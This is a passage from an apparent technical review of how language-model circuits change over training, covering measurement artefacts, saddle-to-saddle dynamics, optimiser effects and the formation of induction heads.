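Other measures describe a circuit's shape. Density is the number of edges divided by the number possible between the same nodes. A k-core is a part of the graph in which every node has at least k neighbours within that part, and a node's core number is the highest k for which it belongs to a k-core. In a triangle with one extra node attached to a corner, the three corners have core number 2 and the extra node has core number 1, so the average is 1.75. A higher average means a more tightly connected centre.

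Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, tracked these measures while training GPT-2 Large further on facts about invented concepts. Density and average core number rose sharply during the first 1.5 epochs and levelled off after about five. Concepts the model learned better tended to have denser circuits, with a rank correlation of 0.45, compared with almost no correlation for random graphs.

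That comparison does not rule out a simple effect of circuit size. Density depends only on the numbers of nodes and edges, so random graphs with the same numbers would have shown the same correlation as the circuits. The early rise is also ambiguous, because the circuit may have changed shape or may just have needed more edges to keep the required 70% of the model's performance.

### A jump made by the cut-off

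Suppose that twenty edges strengthen together during training. Each edge's score rises from 0.04 to 0.06 over ten checkpoints, by 0.002 each time. A researcher counts an edge as part of the circuit once its score reaches 0.05. The table shows how many edges the researcher would count with that cut-off and with two others.

| Checkpoint | Score of each edge | Cut-off 0.045 | Cut-off 0.050 | Cut-off 0.055 |
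|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.044 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.046 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.048 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.054 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.056 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

With a cut-off of 0.05, all 20 edges "appear" at checkpoint 5, although nothing different happened there than at any other checkpoint. If the circuit also contains 30 edges that never change, its similarity to the previous checkpoint is 1 at every checkpoint except checkpoint 5, where it drops to 0.6.

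Sweeping the cut-off exposes the error, because the jump moves from checkpoint 3 to checkpoint 8.

Reporting only the top component also makes a gradual change look like a jump. In pythia-1b, the head that mattered most for verb agreement changed between steps 8,000 and 18,000. But Yao and colleagues found that the new top head's score rose from about 12% at step 5,000 to 22% at step 8,000, 41% at step 18,000 and 55% at step 50,000, while the old top head's score fell from 51% to 9%.

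Choosing the circuit by performance has the same problem. If the top 100 edges keep 79.9% of the performance and the next hundred add almost nothing, a rule that requires 80% may select 200 edges at one checkpoint and 100 at the next. The remedy is again to vary the requirement. When Yao and colleagues repeated their neuron counts at 30% and 70%, the counts still broadly fell over training, although the 70% count for pythia-1b rose again at the last checkpoint. Yao, Li and colleagues raised their requirement from 70% to 80%. The correlation between density and learning hardly changed, but the correlation between learning and a measure of how much connections concentrate on a few hubs fell from 0.44 to 0.32.

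### Spacing, noise and backup components

Wide gaps between checkpoints can make steady turnover look like a sudden reorganisation. If a circuit of 20 heads loses its oldest head and gains a new one every 1,000 steps, versions of the circuit 1,000 steps apart share 19 heads and have a similarity of 0.90. Versions 10,000 steps apart share only 10 heads and have a similarity of 0.33.

In practice, the gaps between checkpoints are often much wider. The last two checkpoints at which Yao and colleagues compared neuron sets are 93,000 steps apart, or 65% of the run. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B through ten checkpoints and saw most of one decline between 76 and 399 billion tokens, a gap longer than the entire training of a Pythia model.

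Uneven spacing between checkpoints can also create an apparent trend. The step count doubles from one early Pythia checkpoint to the next, but by step 100,000 the 1,000 steps between checkpoints add only 1% to the training so far. A circuit that changes by the same amount with every doubling will therefore seem to settle down, because neighbouring checkpoints become more and more alike. Researchers can avoid this by comparing checkpoints that are equally far apart on the time axis they care about.

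Noise in the scores can make a circuit appear to change when the network has not. If twenty edges sit at the cut-off, random error puts each of them in the circuit about half the time. Two estimates of the circuit then share 5 of these edges on average, out of 15 that appear in at least one estimate, so their similarity on these edges is about a third even if the network is frozen. Small sets of examples make this worse, and Tigges and colleagues had only 70 for the task with John and Mary. A useful control is to find the circuit twice at the same checkpoint, using different examples, and measure how similar the two results are. Circuits from different checkpoints are evidence that the network changed only if their similarity is clearly lower than that.

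The procedure returns a circuit even before a model has learned the task, but Tigges and colleagues warn that this circuit is generally meaningless. The procedure selects a circuit that preserves 80% of the model's performance, and at that stage the model has hardly any performance to preserve. The first meaningful circuit will therefore look completely different from the earlier ones, and a plot of circuit similarity will show a break when the ability appears, even if the components formed gradually.

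Scores expressed as a share of performance are unreliable for the same reason. If an ablation changes the agreement gap by 0.02 through noise alone, that is 0.6% of a gap of 3.48 but 40% of a gap of 0.05. Yao and colleagues therefore left the earliest checkpoints out of their head rankings. Li and Subramani had a similar problem with OLMo-2-1B, whose accuracy on several tasks stayed near chance for most of training, so ablations could reduce it very little. For these early stages, researchers can track each component's raw effect without dividing by performance. Tracking only the final circuit's components backwards misses those that contributed earlier and later dropped out.

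Backup components can completely hide a part's role. Suppose heads A and B can each do a job alone. Ablating either one doesn't hurt performance, so both appear unimportant, although ablating both would destroy the ability. If B then gradually loses this ability during training, A's measured importance rises sharply even if A has not changed.

In some models, later components also adjust their activity when an earlier one is ablated and make up for part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Tigges and colleagues think this may help explain why behaviour in Pythia stayed stable while individual heads changed roles, but they did not test it. Ablating components in groups can reveal backups. Holding later components at their original activity can show what a head contributed before they compensated for its loss.

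### Heads or neurons

Li and Subramani tested how much a circuit depends on the units a researcher chooses. They used six tasks, including addition and science questions, and five fully trained models with 2.6 to 4 billion weights. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the top 10% of units as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of those 1,000 circuits.

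Circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks were consistent across examples. With EAP-IG, the task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of an example's circuit, compared with 3.9% for circuits made of single neurons.

But the circuits made of heads and blocks were not specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks, compared with 29.4 points for circuits made of neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components. Fourteen were whole MLP blocks and three were heads, one of which mostly attended to the start of the text whatever the task. Results were similar when ablation replaced activity with averages instead of zeros.

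When a circuit of heads and blocks changes during training, the change may have little to do with the task, because a general-purpose block may have changed. Researchers can check this by seeing whether the circuits for unrelated tasks shift at the same time. They can also miss rewiring if they track only whole blocks, because a block stays in the circuit even if different neurons inside it start doing the computation.

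The list of neurons in a circuit depends heavily on the examples used to find them, so a comparison over training needs the same examples at every checkpoint. Yao and colleagues found many of the same neurons at successive checkpoints, but they averaged each neuron's score over 400 pairs of very similar sentences. That average can be stable even if the model uses different neurons for individual sentences.

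The circuit found also depends on the scoring method. EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and blocks for the same task had an average similarity of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. For neurons, the similarity between the two methods' circuits was 0.16. Ablating the EAP-IG circuits of heads and blocks lowered a model's accuracy by 56% of its original value, beyond the drop from ablating a random set of the same size and make-up. For RelP circuits, the extra drop was 11%.

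This seriously limits what a list of components can show. A difference between two checkpoints is stronger evidence of rewiring if it appears under both scoring methods.

### Doing without a cut-off

One way to avoid a cut-off is to keep every edge and give each a continuous weight. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, calls the result a soft circuit. An edge's weight is the average change in performance when that edge alone is ablated, and two soft circuits are similar if their weights put the edges in a similar order. In the false jump above, each of the twenty weights would rise by 0.002 per checkpoint.

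Sun's own results show how easily a cut-off can return. He compared soft circuits for addition in the finished model gemma-2-2b, one for each of 64 combinations of number lengths, and grouped them into families when their rank correlation exceeded a chosen level. At a level of 0.4, all 64 belonged to one family, but 80% of the families emerged as he raised the level from 0.58 to 0.79. The model was the same throughout, so these families emerged only because their definition had changed. Rank correlation is also sensitive to noise here, because most of the graph's more than 79,000 edges have almost no effect on a given task, and noise largely determines their order.

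Persistent homology instead records what a graph looks like at every cut-off. It starts with the nodes alone and adds the edges from strongest to weakest. Each new edge either joins two separate pieces of the graph or closes a loop, and the method records the edge strength at which this happens. Researchers can compare two records using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest total movement that turns one set of values into the other. If the twenty edges in the example each gain 0.002 from one checkpoint to the next, the distance between neighbouring checkpoints is always 0.04, so there is no jump at checkpoint 5.

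*Neural Persistence* (2018) applied this idea to the weights of ordinary feedforward networks, layer by layer. *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes* (2025) tracked how much a network's structure changes during training by measuring the distance between the records for successive steps. The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) lists several other studies of networks during training. But a graph of all the weights combines those used for every task the network performs, so a change in its shape does not show which ability was involved, or whether any circuit changed.

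Other researchers apply persistent homology to clouds of points. They connect points within a certain distance of each other, gradually increase that distance, and record how long each loop lasts before it fills in. In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to add numbers modulo a prime. Each point was the list of numbers the network used to represent one of the integers.

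While a transformer was only memorising sums modulo 197, its most persistent loop had a value of about 0.08. The value rose to between 0.20 and 0.25 as the network began to get new sums right. This rise fits earlier findings that such networks arrange the numbers around circles. It did not occur when Tang and colleagues shuffled so many training labels that the networks could not generalise.

The result links a change in internal geometry to grokking, but finding numbers arranged in a circle does not identify the connections between components. It also does not show how suddenly the geometry changed. Networks trained on 30% of the sums generalised between around steps 15,000 and 20,000, an interval a third as long as the training before it. The curves are also averages over several seeds, so each network may have changed faster than they suggest.

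Persistence can also differ for reasons that have nothing to do with grokking. Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*, trained image classifiers on data with some wrong labels and compared each network's activity on correctly and wrongly labelled training images. They detected no difference in persistence at epoch 10, but at epoch 50 it was higher for the wrongly labelled images. This held after they corrected for the overall size of the activity, since larger activity raises raw persistence even when the shape of the cloud stays the same. They also estimated how many training labels were wrong, and the average size of the activity gave a slightly better fit than the raw persistence of the loops.

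Gogulapati (2026), in *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision*, treated each neuron's incoming weights as a point and followed 15 small image classifiers through 22 checkpoints. In one middle layer, the point clouds of networks trained on correct labels had more persistent loops than those of networks trained on random labels. This held for all five seeds, but five are too few for his test to reach the conventional level of significance. When he tried to tell from the first five epochs which labels a network was learning from, adding loops to ordinary measurements did not help. He does not claim to have found a phase transition, and he notes that the loops are not cycles in the network.

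To learn about a circuit, researchers would have to apply persistent homology to the scores of its edges at each checkpoint. The resulting record would contain only the strengths of the edges, not their names. If head 9 took over from head 5 with the same pattern of connections and the same scores, the records before and after would be identical. Persistent homology can show that a circuit's shape changed without a jump, but researchers would still have to follow the score of each named component to detect turnover.

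## Why can small, continuous updates produce long plateaus and sudden drops?

Each update changes the weights only slightly, so a jump that remains after every check on the method still needs an explanation. In the slow-then-fast account, the jump comes from parts that depend on one another, and two weights are enough to show how this works.

### Two weights that must multiply to 1

Take a network that multiplies its input by one weight, a, and then by another, b. If the right answer is always the input itself, the two weights must multiply to 1, and a suitable loss is

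½(1 − ab)².

The slope of this loss is −b(1 − ab) for a, and −a(1 − ab) for b. Gradient flow is an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. It moves each weight downhill at a speed equal to the size of its slope:

da/dt = b(1 − ab), db/dt = a(1 − ab).

Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other weight. If both are close to zero, both barely move, although the loss is far from its minimum. At a = b = 0 they don't move at all. That point is a saddle point, because the loss falls if both weights grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs.

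By the product rule, s = ab changes at the rate (a² + b²)(1 − s). Weights that start equal stay equal, so a² + b² is 2s, and

ds/dt = 2s(1 − s).

The solution is an S-shaped curve that reaches one half at t = ½ ln(1/s₀ − 1), where s₀ is the starting value. If s starts at 0.01, 0.0001 or 0.000001, it reaches one half at about t = 2.3, 4.6 or 6.9. The rise from 10% to 90% takes about 2.2 units of time in every case. A smaller start therefore lengthens the plateau without making the rise steeper.

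A smaller starting value of s does make the change more abrupt in one sense, because the rise is shorter relative to the wait before it. From 0.01, s reaches 10% at t = 1.2, and the rise lasts almost twice as long as the wait. From 0.000001, s reaches 10% at t = 5.8, and the rise lasts 38% as long as the wait. For the rise to last only a tenth as long as the wait, s would have to start at about 10⁻²⁰.

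Each step is small. With a learning rate of 0.01, one unit of time is 100 steps, so the rise takes about 220 steps, and s never changes by more than about 0.005 in a single step. During the plateau, s also grows rapidly in relative terms. It starts at 0.000001 and grows ten-thousandfold in the first 4.6 units of time, while the loss falls only from 0.50 to 0.49.

Now suppose a is fixed at 1 and only b can learn. Then ds/dt = 1 − s, which is fastest at the start and slows exponentially. The rise from 10% to 90% still takes 2.2 units of time, but it begins almost immediately. Researchers do the same in real networks when they hold part of the computation fixed to watch the rest learn alone, which they call clamping.

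A large starting weight has a similar effect even if it is free to move. Gradient flow never changes a² − b², because both squares grow at the same rate. If c is this constant difference,

ds/dt = √(c² + 4s²) × (1 − s).

When c is zero, this is the S-shaped curve again. But if a starts at 1 and b at 0, then c = 1 and s starts rising immediately, even though it begins at exactly zero. A plateau therefore requires both weights to be small, not just their product.

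### Longer chains

Adding a third weight lengthens the plateau far more than shrinking the starting weights does. If three equal weights w are trained to multiply to 1, each grows at the rate w²(1 − w³). When w is small, w² is much smaller, so the weights grow very slowly at first.

| Each weight starts at | Two weights: time to reach one half | Three weights: time to reach one half |
|---|---|---|
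| 0.1 | 2.3 | 9.1 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 999 |

With three weights, the rise from 10% to 90% takes about 2.0 units of time from any of these starting values. If the weights start at 0.01, the rise takes only 2% as long as the period before it. Someone who saved a checkpoint every 10 units of time would probably see a flat line followed by a jump, even though the curve is smooth throughout.

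Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived these equations in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear functions between them. Such a network can only learn a linear relationship between inputs and outputs, but its training is nonlinear because the layers' weights are multiplied together.

Saxe and colleagues showed that the training data can be divided into separate associations, each linking a pattern of inputs to a pattern of outputs. From suitable starting weights, a network with one hidden layer learns each association separately, as if it had its own pair of weights. For an association of strength S, the amount learned, u, obeys du/dt = 2u(S − u). The network learns stronger associations sooner, in a time roughly proportional to 1/S.

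This can make the loss fall in steps. Suppose two associations have final strengths of 3 and 1, and both start at 0.000001. The stronger one reaches half its final strength at t = 2.5 and the weaker one at t = 6.9. The loss falls from 5 to about 0.51 by t = 3 as the network learns the stronger association, is still 0.48 at t = 5, and then falls towards zero as the network learns the weaker one.

To test the formula, Saxe and colleagues trained networks on 32 input patterns, each with 1,000 features generated from a branching tree. Linear networks with small random starting weights followed the predicted curves closely, and so did a network with the nonlinear function tanh. They warned that the tanh result probably depended on the task. Tanh is almost linear for small inputs, so they expected the formula to be most accurate early in training and less accurate as the weights grew.

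### From one saddle point to the next

Most real networks are nonlinear and have many interchangeable parts. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) offers a common explanation for plateaus in several kinds of network. It calls the interchangeable parts of a layer units, which can be neurons, attention heads or convolutional kernels (small filters applied across an image), depending on the network.

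Suppose a network with one hidden neuron has reached its lowest possible loss, so its gradient is zero. Now add 99 neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. The larger network gives the same outputs, and its gradient is zero too. Each added neuron is like the two weights at a = b = 0, because changing its incoming weights does nothing while its outgoing weights are zero, and vice versa.

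Zhang and colleagues proved that every such stopping point of a narrow network reappears in wider networks of the same design. Two ways to construct it are adding silent units and splitting a unit into copies that share its output. In the wider network, the stopping point is usually a saddle point, because the extra units let the loss decrease in directions the narrow network didn't have. Part of this result goes back to Fukumizu and Amari's 2000 work on networks with one hidden layer.

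The saddle points are connected by invariant manifolds, which are sets of weight settings that gradient flow cannot leave. For instance, two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. A silent neuron also stays silent. On one of these manifolds, a network with 100 neurons may behave as if it had one or two. Zhang and colleagues call this smaller number the network's effective width.

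A network that starts close to such a manifold can learn in stages, a pattern called saddle-to-saddle dynamics. It first stays near the saddle point for one effective unit, where the loss hardly changes. Small differences between its units grow until it leaves along a path close to the manifold for two effective units. The loss then drops until the network performs about as well as two units can, which brings it to the next saddle point.

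Zhang and colleagues trained six kinds of small network on tasks that needed two units. The six included linear networks, networks with the common nonlinear function ReLU, and simplified attention. All of them paused at a one-unit solution before finding the two-unit one. Among the rival accounts, this is staged assembly, with each stage slow at first and then fast.

### Plateaus caused by the data or by the starting weights

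This series of plateaus and drops appears only if the network learns one piece of the task well before the next. Zhang and colleagues found two reasons why a network might learn the pieces at such different times.

In linear networks, the plateaus and drops come from the data. While the weights are small, they grow exponentially along each association in the data, at a rate proportional to its strength. If two associations have strengths 2 and 1, and the weights along both start at 0.001, then by the time the weights along the stronger one have grown by a factor of 1000, to 1, those along the weaker one have grown by a factor of only √1000, to about 0.03. This happens in all the neurons at the same time, so the whole layer aligns with the stronger association first.

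In linear attention, a simplified form of attention, the plateaus and sudden drops come from the starting weights. Each head's contribution is a product of three sets of weights, so it grows faster than exponentially, and the head that starts ahead quickly outgrows the others. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the equation dv/dt = v². If two heads start at 0.010 and 0.009, the second is still at about 0.08 when the first reaches 1. Under exponential growth, it would be at 0.9. One head therefore learns the first piece of the task almost alone.

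When the starting weights cause the plateau, researchers tracing the circuit would see a particular head join it during the drop, and a different seed may favour a different head. If the data cause the plateau instead, the new association spreads across neurons that were already active, so the list of circuit members might barely change even though the network has learned something new.

Zhang and colleagues checked the distinction by changing the networks and the data in simulations.

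| Change | Linear network (plateaus caused by the data) | Linear attention (plateaus caused by the starting weights) |
|---|---|---|
| More units | Little effect | Shorter plateaus |
| Associations of equal strength | Only the first plateau remains | Shorter plateaus, but they remain |
| Larger random starting weights | Shorter plateaus | Shorter plateaus |

Adding heads helps linear attention because the largest of many random starting values tend to be close together, which gives the leading head less of an advantage. Adding neurons to a linear network doesn't change the strengths of the associations, so the timing stays about the same.

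### When learning is smooth instead

Saddle-to-saddle dynamics occurs only if the network starts near a manifold where it has too few effective units for the task and then leaves each saddle point along a path that adds only one or a few units. If either condition fails, the stages can merge or disappear.

Large random starting weights break the first condition by giving the network many different active units from the beginning, and the loss then usually falls smoothly. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) describes training from large starting weights as "lazy", meaning that each weight stays close to its initial value and the network fits the data through many small adjustments. It contrasts this with training from small starting weights, which change a great deal and adapt to features of the data. With starting weights of intermediate size, Zhang and colleagues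 found shorter and less distinct plateaus, although the networks still learned simpler solutions first.

The first condition also fails if a single unit can do the whole task. For example, in a linear network with one output, one hidden neuron can represent any function the full network can. Such a network can still have an initial plateau near zero, but it has no intermediate solutions where training could plateau again.

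Tanh networks can break the second condition. Near zero, tanh is almost linear, so the neurons first line up as they would in a linear network. But once the weights grow, neurons with proportional weights no longer act like a single neuron. Nothing then guides the network to the next saddle point, and Zhang and colleagues think that tanh networks probably don't show saddle-to-saddle dynamics in general.

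A smooth loss curve is poor evidence that a network has learned nothing new internally. Zhang and colleagues started some linear networks with large weights, but near a manifold with exactly as many effective units as the task required. The loss fell exponentially, without a plateau, yet the networks reached the same kind of compact solution that small starting weights produce. When they started networks with large weights near a manifold with too few effective units, the loss fell immediately but later stalled at plateaus.

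### What happens to the set of neurons

*Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning* (Yang, Poggio and colleagues, 2025) approaches continuity differently, by studying how an update can change a layer's neurons as a group. The paper uses "topology" in the mathematical sense, rather than for the layout of a network's connections. Each neuron is a point whose coordinates are its incoming and outgoing weights, so a layer of 1,024 neurons is a cloud of 1,024 points. The cloud's topology consists of features that stretching and bending don't change, such as the number of separate pieces, loops and cavities.

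This is the topology of the set of neurons, not of a task circuit. It does not include which neurons affect which others or what any of them contributes to a behaviour.

The theorem uses the same symmetry as the invariant manifolds. Swapping two neurons, along with all their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged, so common training methods give identical neurons identical updates. If the update also varies smoothly with the weights, similar neurons must get similar updates. Let K be the most that the update can change per unit of change in the weights, and let η be the learning rate. Two neurons a distance d apart will then, after one step, be at a distance between

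(1 − ηK)d and (1 + ηK)d.

For example, if ηK is 0.5, neurons that are 0.2 apart will be between 0.1 and 0.3 apart after the step. When the learning rate is below 1/K, the lower limit is above zero, so two different neurons can't merge. Training can stretch and bend the set of neurons but can't change its topology. Above 1/K, neurons can merge, which simplifies the set and leaves the layer with fewer distinct neurons. The upper limit applies at any learning rate, so neurons that have merged never separate again.

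Yang and colleagues tested this on a network with 1,024 hidden neurons that learned to recognise handwritten digits. They initially placed the neurons on a sphere, which has one piece, no loops and one cavity. These counts stayed the same while the network learned the task by gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.02, but they changed at a rate of 0.5.

With the Adam optimiser and a very low learning rate, the counts stayed constant at first and changed later in training. For gradient descent, K is the sharpness of the loss, its curvature in the most curved direction. In the Adam runs, the sharpness rose, which lowered the critical learning rate until it fell below the fixed rate. Earlier work found that gradient descent often drives the sharpness up to about 2/η, twice the level at which merging becomes possible. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest that networks first learn the task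 with their topology intact and then simplify. They mention a possible link to grokking but did not test it, and they ran no large-scale experiments.

For a real network, the theorem guarantees only that different neurons stay different, because a finite set of points has no loops or cavities of its own. If ηK is 0.5, the distance between two neurons could still halve at every step and shrink to about a millionth of the original in 20 steps. To count loops and cavities in the experiments, Yang and colleagues had to treat points as neighbours when they were closer than a quarter of the point cloud's diameter.

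The theorem does not explain sudden drops either. The S-shaped curve for two weights occurs at arbitrarily low learning rates, so a steep drop can occur without a change in topology. Rewiring can too, since one neuron can take over another's function while the two remain separate points. Conversely, two neurons could merge without affecting a circuit that uses neither of them.

The upper limit matters more for continuity because it restricts how quickly similar neurons can take on different roles. If ηK is 0.01, two neurons that start a millionth of a unit apart need at least 1,389 steps to move one unit apart.

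### Deeper networks, noise and other optimisers

The results on saddle-to-saddle dynamics rest on strong assumptions. Zhang and colleagues proved that the saddle points and manifolds exist in deep networks, but they analysed movement between them only in simple two-layer networks with small starting weights and gradient flow. Kumar and Haupt extended part of the theory to deeper networks whose output scales with a fixed power of their weights. They proved that if training starts close enough to certain saddle points, it stays nearby for a long time, while the small weights remain small but settle into particular directions. In their experiments, the network then left and approached another saddle point with more active neurons. But they write that proving this continues throughout training in deep networks "remains an open problem".

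Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, worked out how long the first plateau lasts in deep networks with smooth nonlinear activation functions. They gave the first r layers small starting weights of size ε and the other layers weights of ordinary size. When r = 1, the length of the plateau does not depend on ε. When r = 2, it grows as log(1/ε), and when r is 3 or more, it grows as 1/ε^(r−2). Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the plateau about 1.5 times as long when r = 2, 10 times as long when r = 3 and 100 times as long when r = 4. Adding layers with ordinary-sized weights does not change this pattern.

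The plateau also gets shorter as the correlation between the inputs and the correct answers gets stronger. Rawal and DeWeese tested both predictions on two standard image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each kind of comparison, they set the overall time scale from measurements at the smallest ε on MNIST, and the formula then closely predicted the plateaus under the other conditions. It also worked with ordinary gradient descent and with random batches, so the result doesn't depend on infinitely small steps.

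However, their theory doesn't predict a staircase. In a network with a single output, several features of the task left the first saddle point together, in fixed proportions. The theory doesn't cover what happens after that, or tasks like XOR, where neither input alone is correlated with the answer.

Random batches add noise to the gradient. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that this noise mainly changed the timing of the learning stages. Networks trained with noisy gradients still learned strong associations before weak ones, with plateaus in between, but usually took longer. Unlike the barrier that Ersoy and Wiesner studied, which a network needed noise to escape, a saddle point has a downhill route that a network can find without noise unless it starts in exactly the wrong place.

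Corlouer and colleagues also found that the noise along an association peaks before the network has fully learned it, and they suggest using this peak to predict when learning will finish. The peak would give little warning that learning was about to start, because their formula for a four-layer network with clean labels puts it at the point where the network has learned 60% of the association.

The choice of optimiser can matter much more. Muon, which DeepSeek used for its V4 model, updates each weight matrix as a whole. It keeps the directions in the gradient but makes their strengths roughly equal, so a weak signal produces about as large an update as a strong one. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analysed a simplified version without momentum. In deep linear networks, this version avoided the saddle points and learned all the associations at the same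 speed, so the weaker ones finished first. In linear attention, it trained all the heads together, whereas gradient descent trained them one at a time.

Under simplified Muon, each of the two weights moves at a constant speed of 1, however small its gradient. If both start at 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001, their product reaches one half at t = 0.61, 0.70 or 0.71, respectively. The starting size now has little effect on the timing, and the long plateau disappears, although the task and the network are the same.

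Skipping the stages can also change what a network learns. Dragutinović and colleagues trained linear networks to pass four possible messages between seven input sources and seven outputs, using only 14 of the 49 pairings. Gradient descent found a shared representation that also worked for the other 35 pairings. Simplified Muon fitted the training pairings just as well but failed on the rest. They saw a similar difference when they used full Muon to train a two-layer transformer with ordinary attention. In an image task with a misleading clue, Muon did worse than gradient descent when the clue was faint but better when it was strong.

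Adam, Pythia's optimiser, divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. For two weights learning a single task without noise, this would remove most of the plateau, much as simplified Muon does. But in a language model, each weight receives gradients from many tasks at once, so their typical size depends mostly on the other tasks and on noise. A weak signal from one task can therefore stay weak after the division. Long plateaus are still possible under Adam, but we can't expect formulas derived for gradient flow to predict their length.

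## Do induction heads really form all at once?

Induction heads are the best-studied case of a plateau and sudden drop in a transformer's loss. They depend on several parts that are of little use without one another, so the equations for weights that multiply together should apply at least roughly.

### Two heads and four tokens

Suppose a text contains "Anna Weber met Anna" and each word is one token. After the second "Anna", an induction head finds the first one and raises the probability of "Weber", the token that followed it. This works even if the two names never occurred together in the training text, because the head relies on the repetition rather than memorised pairs.

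At first, the residual stream at "Weber" contains no information that "Anna" came before it. A previous-token head in an earlier layer adds this information. At every position, the head attends to the token just before and copies that token's identity into the current position's residual stream.

The induction head, in a later layer, uses this to find the token to copy. Like any attention head, it computes a query at the current position and a key at each earlier one, and it attends most where the two match. Here the query represents "Anna", and each key represents the token before its position. They match at "Weber", so the head attends there and copies "Weber" to the output.

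The induction head needs the previous-token head's output to find the right position, and nothing else uses that output. An ordinary one-layer transformer cannot form this circuit, so one-layer models are a useful control.

### The bump in the loss

The claim that induction heads form abruptly comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, in which Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, or how well each model used earlier text to predict later text, as the loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the loss on the 50th. Early in training, the loss on the 500th token was lower by less than 0.15. Later it was lower by about 0.4, which means that the model typically gave the right token about 1.5 times as high a probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

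Most of this improvement came between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the loss curve had a small bump, a stretch where it fell more steeply than before or after. One-layer models showed none of these changes. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, models with more layers became better at completing the recurring name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

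For the large models, this window came only 1 or 2% of the way through training, but it lasted as long as all the training before it, so it was not abrupt by that comparison. The large models also had only about 15 snapshots each, mostly at doubling intervals, so about one falls inside the window. The small models are better evidence because Olsson and colleagues saved them every 50 steps, or about 50 million tokens. These models changed between roughly 1 and 3 billion tokens, a range with about 40 snapshots. The learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, but no other scheduled change in the training settings fell in that range.

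To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, the team changed the architecture so that a single layer could form them. In this version, each head mixes the key at position j with the key at the position before:

k′ⱼ = σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁.

Training sets the number α, and the function σ converts it to a proportion between 0 and 1. With these "smeared" keys, a head can match "Weber" to the "Anna" before it without help from another head. One-layer models with smeared keys developed in-context learning, which they otherwise never did, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. Barez and colleagues point out that ablating a head in a finished model could not have shown that the head's formation produced the ability. It would show only that the model needs the head at that checkpoint.

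Olsson and colleagues ran such ablations on small models. In those without MLP blocks, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. For larger models, up to 13 billion weights, the evidence was mainly that induction heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved, along with some examples of induction heads that also translated or matched abstract patterns. The researchers acknowledged that both changes could have a common cause. For instance, a large model might gain a general ability to combine its layers at that point, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible.

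### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

These experiments showed when induction heads form, but not why the change is so steep. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studied this in small networks, for which a standard training run took about seven minutes on a laptop. Each training sequence consisted of an image of a handwritten character, its label, a different character, its label, and then one of the two characters again. The network had to give that character's label. The researchers reassigned the labels at random for every sequence, so memorising them did not help.

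The network had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP blocks. Random guessing among the five labels would give 20% accuracy. The network soon reached 50% by assigning equal probability to the two labels in the sequence, and stayed there for a long time. Then the loss fell steeply and accuracy rose to 99.99%. The network also gave the right labels for new characters and new pairs of labels.

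Several heads in the second layer became induction heads. The strongest could reach about 98% accuracy with the other seven ablated, and so could those seven without it. Barez and colleagues cite this work in partial support of steady growth. However, Singh and colleagues also trained networks with only one working head in the second layer, and the steep drop still occurred, though later than with the extra heads.

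Their explanation starts from a model with three vectors, a, b and c, whose products must match those of three target vectors, marked here with asterisks:

½ Σ (a*ᵢb*ⱼc*ₖ − aᵢbⱼcₖ)².

The loss has a saddle point at zero, as it does with two or three weights that must multiply to 1. Clamping c at its target throughout training shortens the plateau. Clamping both b and c removes it, and the loss then falls exponentially from the start. If each vector is replaced by a single weight that starts at 0.01, the time to reach half the target is 99 units with no weights clamped, 4.6 with one clamped, and 0.7 with two.

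Singh and colleagues then clamped parts of the induction circuit in the same way. They set the activity of these parts rather than their weights, because weights borrowed from a network with a different seed can store information in a form that the new network has not learned to use. The table gives the results for networks with one induction head.

| Clamped | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
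| Nothing | Whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Where a previous-token head attends | Everything else | Much the same |
| All of the previous-token step | Matching and copying | Steeper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential fall |
| Copying | Previous-token step and matching | Small plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
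| Previous-token step and copying | Matching | Closer to an exponential fall |

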